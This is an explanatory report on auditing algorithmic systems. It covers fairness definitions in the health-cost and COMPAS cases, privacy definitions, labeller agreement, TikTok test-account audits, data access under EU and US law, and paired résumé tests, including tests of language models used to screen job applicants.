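Researchers disagree about whether an ordinary validity check would have caught the problem. Jacobs and Wallach class it as a failure of discriminant and predictive validity. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional check would have approved cost as a sound measure of how much care people use. That is probably right if the checker defines the construct as use of care, or pools all the patients, because sicker people cost more on average. A checker who defines the construct as need for care and compares groups will find the fault. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* recommends doing this before launch, with linked insurance and clinical records.

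The manufacturer confirmed the finding, then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined health with cost. The new target cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims* reports that in October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators asked UnitedHealth Group, which used the algorithm, to prove the algorithm was not biased or stop using it.

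A federal rule followed in 2024. It bans discrimination by clinical decision tools and gave health providers until May 2025 to comply (La Cava, Cohen and Aysola, 2025, *The future of algorithmic nondiscrimination compliance in the affordable care act*). Enforcement is uncertain. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* notes that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had taken down several of its online compliance resources. In June 2026, HHS announced that a court had struck down the rule's gender-identity provisions and that HHS would keep enforcing the protections against racial discrimination, but the announcement does not mention algorithms.

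Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) found in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* that 57% of US hospitals with predictive AI said they had evaluated all or most of their models for bias in 2024, up from 44% a year earlier. Another 21% did not know. We can't tell from these answers what the hospitals compared the predictions with, and a hospital that compared predicted costs with actual costs would have judged the algorithm that Obermeyer's team studied to be unbiased.

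### Two definitions that conflict: the COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe, scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Better data would not have settled the argument over it. The news organisation ProPublica compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with whether the defendants reoffended over the next two years. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) reported that the tool was right about equally often for white defendants (59%) and Black defendants (63%), but that its mistakes differed. Among people who did not reoffend, it rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among people who did reoffend, it rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

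Northpointe replied that a high score meant the same thing for Black and white defendants, because similar shares of high scorers in each group went on to reoffend. This standard is called *predictive parity*, and ProPublica's is called *error rate balance*. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) found in the same data that COMPAS roughly met predictive parity but failed error rate balance.

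ProPublica made a mistake with a cut-off date, which left too many reoffenders in its data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) puts the two-year reoffending rate at 36.2% instead of 45.1%. However, the correction barely changes the error rates, so it does not settle the dispute.

Chouldechova showed that the conflict follows from arithmetic. For any one group, let

- *p* be the base rate, the share of people who reoffend;
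- PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of flagged people who reoffend;
- FNR, the false negative rate, be the share of reoffenders whom the tool does not flag;
- FPR, the false positive rate, be the share of non-reoffenders whom it does flag.

In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the tool correctly flags *pN*(1 − FNR) of them. Correct flags make up a share PPV of all flags, so the number of wrong flags is *pN*(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives

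FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If PPV is the same in two groups and *p* is not, then FPR or FNR has to differ, unless every flag is correct.

A tool that predicts reoffending can have a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in two groups and still have different false positive rates. Suppose each group has 1,000 people. In the group with a base rate of 50%, 500 people reoffend and the tool flags 350 of them. With a PPV of 0.7, it must flag 500 people in total, so it wrongly flags 150 of the 500 who do not reoffend, or 30%. In the group with a base rate of 30%, it correctly flags 210 people and wrongly flags 90 of the 700 who do not reoffend, or about 13%. To raise that rate to 30%, it would have to wrongly flag 210 of the 700. Half of the flags in that group would then be correct, compared with 70% in the other.

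In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. (The cut-off mistake presumably inflated both, but the argument needs only a difference.)

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar theorem for scores that state a probability. It concerns three conditions. The first, called calibration, is that a score of 60% means a 60% chance of reoffending in each group. The second is that non-reoffenders have the same average score, *x*, in both groups, and the third is that reoffenders have the same average score, *y*. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, *p*, so *p* = *py* + (1 − *p*)*x*, which rearranges to *x* = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × (1 − *y*). If *p* differs between the groups while *x* and *y* do not, the only solution is *y* = 1 and *x*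 = 0. All three conditions can therefore hold only if the base rates are equal or the score never errs. The theorem also applies to a judge who estimates risks by hand.

Jacobs and Wallach conclude that ProPublica and Northpointe were arguing about values. A judge who reads a score wants it to mean the same thing for every defendant, while a defendant who would not have reoffended cares about the chance of being wrongly flagged. Chouldechova's analysis gives a way to estimate the consequences of wrongful flags. If a high score added twelve months to a sentence, then with ProPublica's error rates, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about 2.6 months more on average than their white counterparts. If a high score led to drug treatment instead, missing somebody who needed it might be the worse error.

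Both sides also relied on a proxy, because COMPAS counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the gap in base rates reflects policing. Before running any numbers, an auditor therefore has to declare which kind of equality the norm requires and what will count as the outcome.

### Which norms to test when people disagree

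ProPublica and Northpointe presumably agreed that a risk score should not be racially biased, but they disagreed on how to define bias. Many norms that sound uncontroversial lead to similar disagreements once someone has to define them.

Voting does not always resolve such disagreements. Suppose three people rank what a news feed should put first. One ranks accuracy first, then civility, then variety. Another ranks civility first, then variety, then accuracy, and the third ranks variety first, then accuracy, then civility. By two votes to one, the group prefers accuracy to civility, civility to variety, and variety to accuracy, so it has no overall ranking. Korinek and Balwit cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that every method of combining individual rankings, except letting one person decide, has problems of this sort.

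Korinek and Balwit propose testing only the choices on which a society largely agrees. People may agree that A is better than both B and C without agreeing on how to rank B and C. A system then breaks a social norm if it picks B when A is available, but not if it picks B over C when A is unavailable. Korinek and Balwit accept near-universal agreement as enough, for instance on not actively discriminating against minorities, and they regard legal rights such as those in Europe's data protection law as a record of partial agreement. Sometimes a society also agrees to leave a choice to the operator, such as how to design a product.

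This is a sensible starting point because it keeps auditors from passing off their own preferences as society's. But it gives no guidance where there is little agreement. Korinek and Balwit point out that larger groups agree on less, so a platform with users in a hundred countries would be held to fewer shared norms than a village message board. Broad agreement can also be unjust, since a majority may accept a practice that harms a few people. Rights help those people only if the rights have already been established.

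An auditor can at least find out how far people agree on a norm by showing them its definition and the hard cases, and by including the people the norm is meant to protect. If most accept the definition, breaches of it are violations. If they split, the auditor can publish the figure under each definition without using the word "violation". The auditor can also test the operator against the law or its own published rules, which gives a firmer answer but only shows whether the operator complied with them.

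### Two definitions of privacy

In 2004, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed *contextual integrity*, the view that a flow of information respects privacy if it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. For example, a doctor can discuss a patient's depression with a specialist but not with the patient's employer. To describe a flow, an auditor records who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared, such as consent or confidentiality.

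An auditor can observe much of this. For example, a browser test can catch a health website sending the address of a page about depression to an advertising company. The terms on which the company receives the data are harder to establish because they are often in private contracts, and a browser test cannot detect a later sale of the data. The auditor also needs evidence of the setting's norms from law, professional codes or surveys, and may find that people disagree about them.

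*Differential privacy*, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, ignores the setting. It is a mathematical limit on how much the output of a computation can reveal about any one person. A randomised procedure *M* satisfies it at level ε if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's record, and any set *S* of possible outputs,

Pr[*M*(*D*) is in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) is in *S*]

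The smaller ε is, the less the output can depend on that person. Suppose a survey asks people whether they have cheated on their taxes, and each person secretly flips a coin before answering. On heads they tell the truth. On tails they flip again and say yes for heads and no for tails. A cheat says yes 75% of the time and an honest person 25%, a ratio of 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. No single answer proves whether that person cheated, but the survey can still estimate how common cheating is.

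An auditor can test such a procedure by running it many times on two datasets that differ in one record and comparing the outputs. If cheats said yes 90% of the time and honest people 10%, the ratio would be 9, ε would be at least 2.2, and a claim that ε is 1.1 would be false. These tests can refute a claim but can't prove one, because there are too many pairs of datasets to try. To prove a claim, the auditor has to read the design, which usually requires the operator's cooperation.

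A system can satisfy one definition and fail the other. The doctor's letter to the specialist fits its setting but provides no differential privacy, since it discloses one patient's information in full. If an insurer used differentially private hospital statistics to raise premiums for a whole town, the mathematical limit would still hold, but many residents would object that they gave the information to get treatment.

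### When labellers disagree

Deciding whether a post is hateful takes judgement, unlike checking whether a site set a cookie, so auditors usually ask several people to label the same items. Raw agreement between them can mislead when violations are rare. Suppose two labellers each flag 5% of posts and agree on 95% of all posts. If they had each flagged 5% at random, they would still have agreed on 90.5%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, divides their improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible: (95 − 90.5)/(100 − 90.5), or about 0.47. In this example, 2.5% of posts were flagged by both labellers and 7.5% by at least one, so the measured prevalence is three times as high if one flag is enough than if two are required.

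The remedy depends on why the labellers disagree, which the auditor can find out by asking them to explain their labels for a sample of the disputed items. If one of them misread a post, a third opinion will usually settle the disagreement. If the instructions were unclear, perhaps about whether quoting a slur counts as a violation, the auditor should rewrite them and have the items labelled again.

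Labellers sometimes still disagree after reading carefully and understanding the rules. A majority vote hides that disagreement, and can hide the violation too. If only members of the targeted group recognised a coded insult, and they made up a tenth of the labellers, they would form a majority on a random panel of three less than 3% of the time. It is better to keep every label, report the results separately for different groups of labellers, and ask again who owes what to whom. If the norm exists to protect the targeted group, there is a good case for giving its members' judgement more weight. Where the case is less clear, the auditor can report the whole range, in the example 2.5% to 7.5%.

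Auditors increasingly use language models for labelling, which may be more consistent than people. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to models used this way, and separates random errors, which make a measure unreliable, from systematic ones, which make it invalid. A model that misses a coded insult every time is consistent, but its labels are invalid. Auditors need to check the model against human labels, if only to get the error rates needed to correct prevalence estimates. But if the human labels are majority votes, the check will count the model as correct when it misses an insult that the majority also missed.

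## Getting to see what the system does

An auditor who has defined a violation still needs outputs to check, and the operator usually holds the only complete record of them. In 2014, Sandvig and colleagues sorted ways around this problem into five audit designs. In a *code audit*, the auditor reads the program. In a *noninvasive user audit*, the auditor asks ordinary users what they did and saw. In a *scraping audit*, a program sends the system many requests and saves the responses. In a *sock-puppet audit*, a program poses as a user, and in a *crowdsourced audit*, real people do the testing.

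These designs require operators to do no more than publish their code. Some operators now also supply data, partly because European law requires it. In *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2023) proposed letting auditors query the ranking system itself. Most researchers still work from outside and rarely see code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) report that only one of the 176 audits in a 2025 review inspected source code.

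### A test-account audit, step by step

A *test account*, or sock puppet, is an account that a researcher or a program runs to record what a system shows a given kind of user. The auditor controls the account's stated age, location and behaviour, so they can compare accounts that differ in only one respect.

In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, Saffari and Pierri (2026) used test accounts to measure how much harmful video TikTok shows to people of different ages in France, Italy and Sweden. They opened 36 accounts, three in each country for each of the stated ages 13, 16, 19 and 40. They routed each account's traffic through a server in its assigned country, because TikTok uses internet addresses to determine location.

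For five days per country around New Year 2026, a script scrolled through the accounts' "For You" feeds on TikTok and saved the data that TikTok sent to the browser. In April 2026 the accounts scrolled, searched for a term that might lead to harmful videos, and scrolled again. The researchers fixed the 21 search terms in advance, including "casino", "blood" and "lose weight", and translated them into each language. The two rounds collected 36,971 different videos.

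For the third step, labelling, the researchers listed 13 kinds of harm, including self-harm, hate speech and gambling, based on TikTok's own rules. Two native speakers per country took about five days each to label 100 videos. At that pace, one person would need about five years to label the whole collection, so the researchers tested four AI models against the human labels and chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They gave it each video's caption, a transcript and eight still frames. The model labelled a sample of the 36,971 videos for about $50 in total. The harm rates come from the roughly 5,200 usable labels.

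When the accounts only scrolled, the model classified about a quarter of the videos shown to 13-year-olds as harmful: 24.5% in France, 27.9% in Italy and 23.7% in Sweden. For 19-year-olds, the share varied much more between countries, at 22.5% in France, 48.6% in Italy and 38.4% in Sweden. Sexually suggestive videos were the largest category in every country.

Searching raised the rate to between 35% and 56%. In ten of the twelve combinations of country and age, this was 1.5 to 7.5 times the rate just before the search. Afterwards, the rate in the feed returned to roughly its earlier level. The increase alone is not surprising, because the searches were for harmful material. It is more worrying that 24% to 35% of the results for 13-year-olds were of kinds that TikTok restricts to adults, close to the share for adult accounts. The researchers saw no warnings or blocks on these searches.

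The exact percentages are uncertain because the model's labels agreed only moderately with the human labels (a Cohen's kappa of 0.42). The uncorrected French figures for the two rounds combined were all 32.4% or lower, but when Saffari and Pierri corrected for the model's errors, the estimate for 40-year-olds in France rose to about 49%. Italy lost its lead at that age but kept it at the three younger ages. The comparison before and after a search is more reliable because the same model labelled both sets, though its error rate could still differ between them.

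An earlier pilot shows how much the method affects the results. In *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok*, Xue, Corso and colleagues (2025) ran 20 accounts in Italy and estimated that fewer than 10% of videos were harmful under scrolling and about 28% under search. Their model was given only the videos' descriptions and probably missed many harmful videos. When people labelled 100 of the pilot's videos, half of them from searches, they judged 41 harmful, whereas the model's rates imply fewer than 20. The higher figures in 2026 therefore don't show that TikTok became worse.

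The accounts also behaved differently, waiting 10 to 20 seconds between videos in the pilot and at most one second in the later study. Few teenagers scroll in either way. The studies therefore show what TikTok can serve to an account with a given age, not what an average teenager sees. To prove that the feed caused the exposure, researchers would also need to compare it with another way of ranking the videos.

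### Advertising that the law does not count

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes very large platforms and search engines assess risks, undergo audits and give researchers data. It also bans platforms from using profiles of minors to choose which advertisements to show them. But the law counts something as an advertisement only if somebody pays the platform to promote it. If a make-up brand pays an influencer to praise a lipstick but doesn't pay TikTok, the ban doesn't cover the video.

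To see what difference this makes, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues ran pairs of test accounts in *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026). Each pair had a minor aged 16 or 17 and an adult aged 20 or 21, with the same sex, location and interest (beauty, fitness or gaming). The researchers dropped a fourth pair, interested in politics, because their software labelled its videos unreliably. Each account spent a day searching for its topic and watching, liking and saving matching videos. Then, for an hour a day over ten days in December 2025, it watched matching videos in its feed and skipped the rest.

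The accounts received 7,095 videos, and software classified 1,346 of them as commercial. Two researchers each checked 113 of these classifications and agreed with about nine in ten. TikTok seemed to be obeying the ban on profiled advertising. The three minors received 28 formal advertisements in total, compared with 515 for the adults, and those 28 did not consistently match the minors' interests.

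The minors also saw 237 commercial videos outside TikTok's advertising system, and 223 of these were not labelled as commercial. About 92% of all 237 videos matched the account's interest. On the account interested in beauty, 92% of these videos were about beauty, compared with 6% on the other two minors' accounts.

Ordinary personalisation would produce this result, because an account used to watch only gaming videos will be shown more of them, and some will be promotions. The adults' accounts showed the same pattern, a little less strongly. The audit is therefore good evidence that TikTok personalises unlabelled promotions for minors as it does other videos, but it doesn't show that TikTok singles minors out for them. Three minors' accounts are also too few to estimate how much of this advertising teenagers see.

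### Why these findings date quickly

In early 2025, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues tried to repeat two earlier audits that had used test accounts to study what shapes the TikTok feed (*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, 2025). It took them about nine person-months. The published code for one audit lacked essential parts, and the link to the other's code no longer worked. One of the original accounts had simulated interest in a sporting event that was by then years in the past. TikTok also changed the structure of its web pages several times while the researchers were working, and each change could break their program.

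The results had changed too. The earlier audits had found that following a creator influenced the feed most, but Mosnar and colleagues found that watching a video for longer did. The feeds of two accounts that behaved identically were now only 10% similar on average, judged by hashtags, down from 35% in the older study. Accounts that behave identically can therefore see very different videos by chance, and an auditor could easily mistake that difference for an effect of age or interest.

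TikTok may have changed its algorithm, but the researchers could not be sure, partly because the earlier teams had not released the videos their accounts were shown. The earlier methods also had faults. In some tests, accounts watched a smaller fraction of each video they were supposed to like than of the other videos.

TikTok banned five of the new audit's accounts during the study and fifteen more afterwards. It banned accounts in Italy so quickly that the researchers stopped auditing there. They then used their right under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to request the data that TikTok held on their accounts. The viewing history matched almost exactly, but most of the accounts' likes and follows were missing. Data from genuine users of the website had the same gap, while actions in the phone app appeared as expected.

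So if a study finds that likes have little effect, the reason could simply be that TikTok never recorded them. Solarova's accounts also used the website, so TikTok may not have counted their likes either, although it presumably recorded what they watched.

A sound audit runs a control account at the same time as the account under test, with only one difference between them. It also includes several identical accounts to measure how much feeds differ by chance. Saffari and Pierri ran three identical accounts for each age and country, and found that the accounts in a group got similar harm rates when they searched. After the test, the auditor requests the accounts' data to check that the operator recorded what the accounts did.

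It also helps to try more than one measure of similarity. On a strict measure of shared hashtags, most of the foreign feeds that Mosnar and colleagues collected had almost nothing in common with American ones. On a looser measure, they were about 65% similar to American feeds, compared with 80% to 90% for two American feeds. The auditor also publishes the code and the list of videos, and repeats the audit on a schedule because a single audit covers only a few weeks.

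All this makes test accounts more expensive than they look. Imana and colleagues point out that each one may need its own hardware and phone number. Solarova's team needed powerful computers to analyse videos while the accounts were running, and people to watch over them. Test accounts also raise ethical problems. Sandvig and colleagues note that audits of this kind use deception and waste innocent people's time, which they think only an important question can justify. Fake accounts also add false views and likes to a platform, so Mosnar and colleagues kept the number of accounts small and undid what they could afterwards.

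### Scraping

An auditor who wants to know what a system shows to a stranger doesn't need an account with a history, and the crawlers in the cookie studies didn't use one. Simple repeated searches can be enough. Sandvig and colleagues describe how Benjamin Edelman found in 2010 that Google placed its own health service first for health-related searches, although the company had said it would never hard-code such a preference.

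Scraping costs little per page, and other researchers can repeat it. But it reveals little about a personalised system, because the program collects only what the system shows a visitor with no history. The program also needs constant repair. It typically fails by misreading a page without giving an error message, as when Bouhoula's crawler missed the Greek cookie buttons because of a mistranslation. Operators can block scrapers or use a robots.txt file to ask them to stay away. The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports says it is unclear in most jurisdictions whether that request has legal force.

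### Data donation

In *data donation*, real users give researchers a record of what a system showed them or decided about them. Savvas Zannettou and colleagues used it to study TikTok in 2024. Under the GDPR, users can ask TikTok for a copy of their data, including the videos they have watched, and the participants gave their copies to the researchers. According to Mosnar and colleagues' summary of the results, people did not finish most of the videos they were shown, and they liked a growing share of recommendations over time. The median user watched about 90 videos a day. Xue and colleagues used that figure to decide how many videos their test accounts should view, which makes such accounts a little more realistic.

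Donors can also install a browser extension that records what they see as they see it. Researchers at New York University used one called Ad Observer to collect political advertisements from volunteers' Facebook feeds. They found that Facebook's public library of political advertisements routinely missed some, which nobody could have learned from the library itself. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts. Browser extensions also miss most social media use, because they work on computers and most people use a phone. Imana and colleagues cite a figure that 98.3% of Facebook users use the phone app.

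The main weakness of donated data is that users decide for themselves whether to donate. Suppose that 10% of users have feeds full of extreme dieting videos, and that these users, perhaps because they are worried, are three times as likely as others to volunteer. They will then make up 25% of the donors, and a researcher who doesn't correct for this will report that the problem is two and a half times as common as it is. Weighting the donors to match the population by age and sex does not remove the error if these users volunteered because they were worried. The bias can also go the other way, since people may be unwilling to hand over their most embarrassing histories.

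Donation also gives the researcher no control over what users do. If two donors see different things, the cause could be their age, their past behaviour or chance. Donated data are better than test accounts for finding out what people really see, but worse for comparisons.

### What published code can and cannot show

X published much of the code for its recommendation system in 2023 and a major update in September 2025. Elon Musk, who owns X, said in 2023 that the release would let outsiders determine "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users".

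Bekavac and Mayer tested this claim against the 2025 release. It has about 615,000 lines of code, too many to read in full, so they started with the finished timeline and traced each decision back to the code and data that produced it. They set aside code that nothing in the current system calls. They recorded 13 dead ends, where the trace led to something missing from the release.

They sorted the parts of the system into four classes, according to how much an outsider can inspect:

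| What the release contains | Example |
|---|---|
| The rule and its settings | X drops posts more than 48 hours old before ranking |
| The rule, but not the settings in use | X lowers the score of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow |
| Only the request to an outside system | X's language model, Grok, labels posts as spam |
| Only a name | An internal table lists "evergreen" posts, which get extra ways of reaching users |

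The code reduces the score of a reply from somebody the viewer does not follow to 56% of the original, multiplying it by 0.75 because it comes from a stranger and by 0.75 again because it is a reply. But X can replace these default settings while the system is running. The 30 weights that determine how much a predicted like, reply or report counts all default to zero. A system with those weights would not rank anything, so the real values must be elsewhere. The code also lacks the models that predict the likes and replies.

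Outsiders can still learn some things from the release. In 2023, X's code multiplied the scores of paying "Blue" subscribers by four for viewers who followed them and by two for viewers who did not. In the 2025 release, those multipliers are gone or sit in code that no longer runs. Subscriber status is now an input to the ranking model, and outsiders can't tell whether it raises a post's score. To find out, Bekavac and Mayer suggest having X score matched posts with the status switched on and off.

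They also found that Grok labels posts as politically left, right or neutral when X switches the feature on. According to a comment in the code, X uses this label only for statistics, and nothing in the release contradicts that. But systems outside the release could read the label.

A typical error in code audits is to treat abandoned code as if it were still in use. X left old code in place, including 36 references to settings that no longer exist. An auditor who didn't check whether the code still runs could accuse X of something it stopped doing years ago. Outsiders also can't confirm that the published code is what X uses. In January 2026 X released a separate, rewritten version, which Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse. Their audit is best read as a list of questions for X. To learn what the system does to users, an auditor still has to observe its outputs or obtain records from the operator.

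### Data from the operator, and Article 40

Operators offer some data through public libraries and research interfaces. These are convenient, but the operator decides what they include. TikTok's library of commercial content lists influencers' paid posts only if the influencers have labelled them, so it omits the unlabelled posts that Solarova's team was looking for. Operators can also make honest mistakes, as when Facebook gave researchers faulty data through a programme called Social Science One and undermined the work they had based on it.

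Article 40 of the DSA requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to provide some of this access. It has separate rules for public and internal data.

Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on the platform, such as public posts and their view counts. Researchers who study risks to society in the EU can ask the platform for it directly. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect the data.

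Article 40(4) covers internal data, such as records of what the platform recommended to whom. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks the project and the researcher's institution. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for a change, arguing that it doesn't have the data or that sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets, and the regulator decides whether to agree. Under Article 40(3), regulators can also require a platform to explain how its recommendation system works.

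The detailed rules for vetted access took effect only at the end of October 2025. Bekavac and Mayer say requests are becoming more common. They also note that the law neither mentions nor excludes source code, so researchers may be able to request it. Platforms don't always comply. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the DSA, one of which concerned researchers' access to data. The TikTok audits of 2026 still relied on test accounts.

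Mosnar's and Solarova's teams both argue that Article 40(12) allows them to break TikTok's rules against automated accounts when they study such risks. This is a reasonable reading of the law's purpose, but the text refers to access to public data and does not mention fake accounts. A platform could also argue that a personalised feed isn't public. Researchers who rely on this reading take some legal risk.

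The GDPR gives people the right to obtain their own data, which makes data donation possible and let Mosnar's team check its accounts. But it also restricts research by protecting the people in a dataset, with special protection for information such as health and political opinions, both of which a viewing history can easily reveal. Researchers who receive such records need a legal basis for using them and a secure place to keep them.

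### Querying the ranking system

Imana and colleagues propose giving auditors access that reveals less about users than internal records do. Platforms calculate a *relevance score*, a prediction of how likely a user is to engage with a post or an advertisement, and use it to decide what to show. In their scheme, an auditor could test these scores for bias without seeing the code or any individual's score.

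To audit an engineering job advertisement, an auditor would recruit men and women who are qualified for the job and upload the advertisement with a separate list of people for each sex. The platform would score how relevant the advertisement is to each person, count how many people in each group received each score, add random noise to the counts, and return them. The auditor would then compare the groups. If the system treats qualified men and women equally, similar shares of each should get high scores.

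The noise provides differential privacy, and ε sets its strength. Suppose 300 of 1,000 qualified women get a high score. If ε is 0.1, the noise will typically change that count by about 10, or one percentage point. In a group of 10,000, the same noise would change the share by only a tenth of a point, so the auditor can make up for the noise by recruiting more people. Imana and colleagues calculate that this kind of test would need about four times as many people with typical settings, and never more than 6.34 times as many. Repeated queries about the same people gradually weaken the protection, so the number of queries has to be limited.

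This design would have helped with the careers advertisement, because a relevance score does not include the rival advertisers' bids that complicated Lambrecht and Tucker's analysis. For the same reason, the scores might have looked fair even though the advertisement reached fewer women, so an auditor who wants to know what happened to users also needs delivery records.

The scheme also depends on the platform to run the real system and report the results truthfully. Imana and colleagues argue that legal penalties would discourage cheating, citing the heavy penalties Volkswagen paid for breaking emissions rules. The example is only partly reassuring, since the threat of penalties didn't stop Volkswagen from breaking the rules. The scheme was still a proposal when they published it, and building it would require a platform's cooperation.

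### Legal risks in the United States

American researchers have worked with less legal protection. The main worry, according to Consumer Reports in 2022, is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law against hacking. A prosecutor or a company could argue that anyone who breaks a website's terms of service is using it without authorisation. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), when it ruled that someone with access to a database did not break the law by using it for a forbidden purpose. But Consumer Reports warned that another court could rule differently on different facts, and that states have their own hacking laws.

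A researcher who isn't liable under hacking laws can still be sued for breach of contract, because most platforms' terms forbid fake accounts or scraping. Reverse engineering can violate the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted material. Even data that a company shares willingly can contain other people's copyrighted pictures or text. Some courts have refused to enforce contracts that stop people from publishing test results, but a university or a small charity may not be able to afford to fight the case in court.

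Legal threats can therefore stop research without a court ruling. Facebook has threatened to sue researchers who collected data from its site, according to Imana and colleagues. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill introduced in Congress in December 2022, proposed vetted access similar to Europe's, with the National Science Foundation approving projects.

### Operators' objections

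Operators say that opening their data would endanger users' privacy. The Cambridge Analytica case supports this concern. The political consultancy obtained data on people who took an online quiz and on their Facebook friends, who had not consented. Donated data can also expose third parties if it includes messages or friends' posts.

The objection is much weaker against research that doesn't collect such data. Ad Observer recorded only the advertisement, the advertiser and Facebook's explanation of why the user was seeing it, yet Facebook shut down its researchers' accounts. For more sensitive questions, the platform can add noise, as in Imana's scheme, or let vetted researchers work with the data on a secure system. But noise can hide harm to a small group, which is sometimes the group that matters most.

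The other common objection is that ranking methods are trade secrets and publishing them would help competitors and spammers. Spammers are a serious concern, since anyone who knows exactly what triggers a spam filter can avoid it. But most audits need a system's outputs, not its code, and a regulator can require confidentiality when an audit needs the code. Bekavac and Mayer add that outsiders cannot judge whether X had good reason to leave something out of its release. A regulator with access to the missing part could make that judgment.

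Governments have also overridden commercial secrecy before. In the early days of computerised flight booking, American Airlines ran a reservation system called SABRE that listed its own flights first, even when other airlines' flights were shorter and cheaper. The airline's president told Congress that this advantage was the reason for building the system. In 1984, as Sandvig and colleagues recount, the US Civil Aeronautics Board ordered operators of reservation systems to tell anyone who asked which criteria they used to rank flights and the weight of each. The same rule would be harder to apply to a modern feed, which has thousands of inputs and many more people trying to manipulate it, but it could still cover a few important facts, such as whether paying users get a boost.

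### Which access for which violation

The access an auditor needs depends on the violation, and several of the cases in this report require the operator's own records.

| Violation | Access that can reveal it | What needs further access |
|---|---|---|
| Websites that track visitors after a refusal | Scraping | Later sale of the data: contracts |
| Wrong chatbot answers about voting | Direct questions to the ordinary product | How often voters get wrong answers: donated or internal chat records |
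| Harmful videos shown to children | Test accounts | What real children see: donated data or internal records |
| Unlabelled advertising to minors | Test accounts | Proof of payment: contracts between brands and influencers |
| Scam advertisements | Donated data, for examples | The total: internal records |
| Job advertisements that reach fewer women | An advertiser's account | The platform's own part: privileged queries and records of rival bids |
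| Hidden boosts for paying users | Published code with the settings in use | The effect on what people see: internal records or scores for matched posts |
| Freelancers who drop out of search results | Dated internal records of rankings | Lost income: records of jobs and pay |
| Sick patients passed over for extra care | Risk scores linked to health records | The effect on their health: later medical records |
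| Debt notices sent without checking earnings | Case files, usually through a court or an official inquiry | Whether each debt was real: payslips or employers' records |

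## Testing for unequal treatment of groups

Once auditors can observe a system, they can check whether it treats groups differently. To do that, they need to compare people who differ in a protected attribute but in nothing else that could justify a different result. Real records rarely contain such people, so auditors often create fictitious profiles.

### The paired test

In a *paired test*, the auditor gives a decision-maker two inputs that differ only in a protected attribute, or in a signal of one such as a name, and compares the results. If one version consistently does better, the attribute or signal must be the reason.

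In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. Most employers got two stronger résumés and two weaker ones. One résumé of each strength had a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other had a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh. Résumés with white names got about one callback for every 10 sent, and those with Black names got about one for every 15. A white name increased callbacks as much as eight more years of experience did.

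Bertrand and Mullainathan took the names from Massachusetts birth certificates, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which are more common among Black people but did not strike many respondents as Black. A name can also suggest social class, which could affect the results of any test that uses names to signal race. The researchers compared callbacks for each name with the education of mothers who had chosen it and found little relationship. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of tests for language models, describes its names as a deliberately coarse stand-in for race.

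Earlier researchers had sent pairs of actors to job interviews. Actors are expensive, no two are identical, and they know what the study is about. Résumés avoid these problems, but they test only the first step of hiring.

An average across employers can also hide differences between them. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 job applications to 108 large companies. Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points on average, but the gap varied widely between companies. The average gap between men and women was too small to distinguish from chance, because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

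### Language models that screen applicants

An auditor can run the same test on language models. If the auditor sends each résumé in a separate request, the model can't detect that only the name has changed.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested whether fourteen models treat Black and white applicants differently, using about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States. For each advertisement they wrote four pairs of profiles. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a Black name and the other a white name. They told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs.

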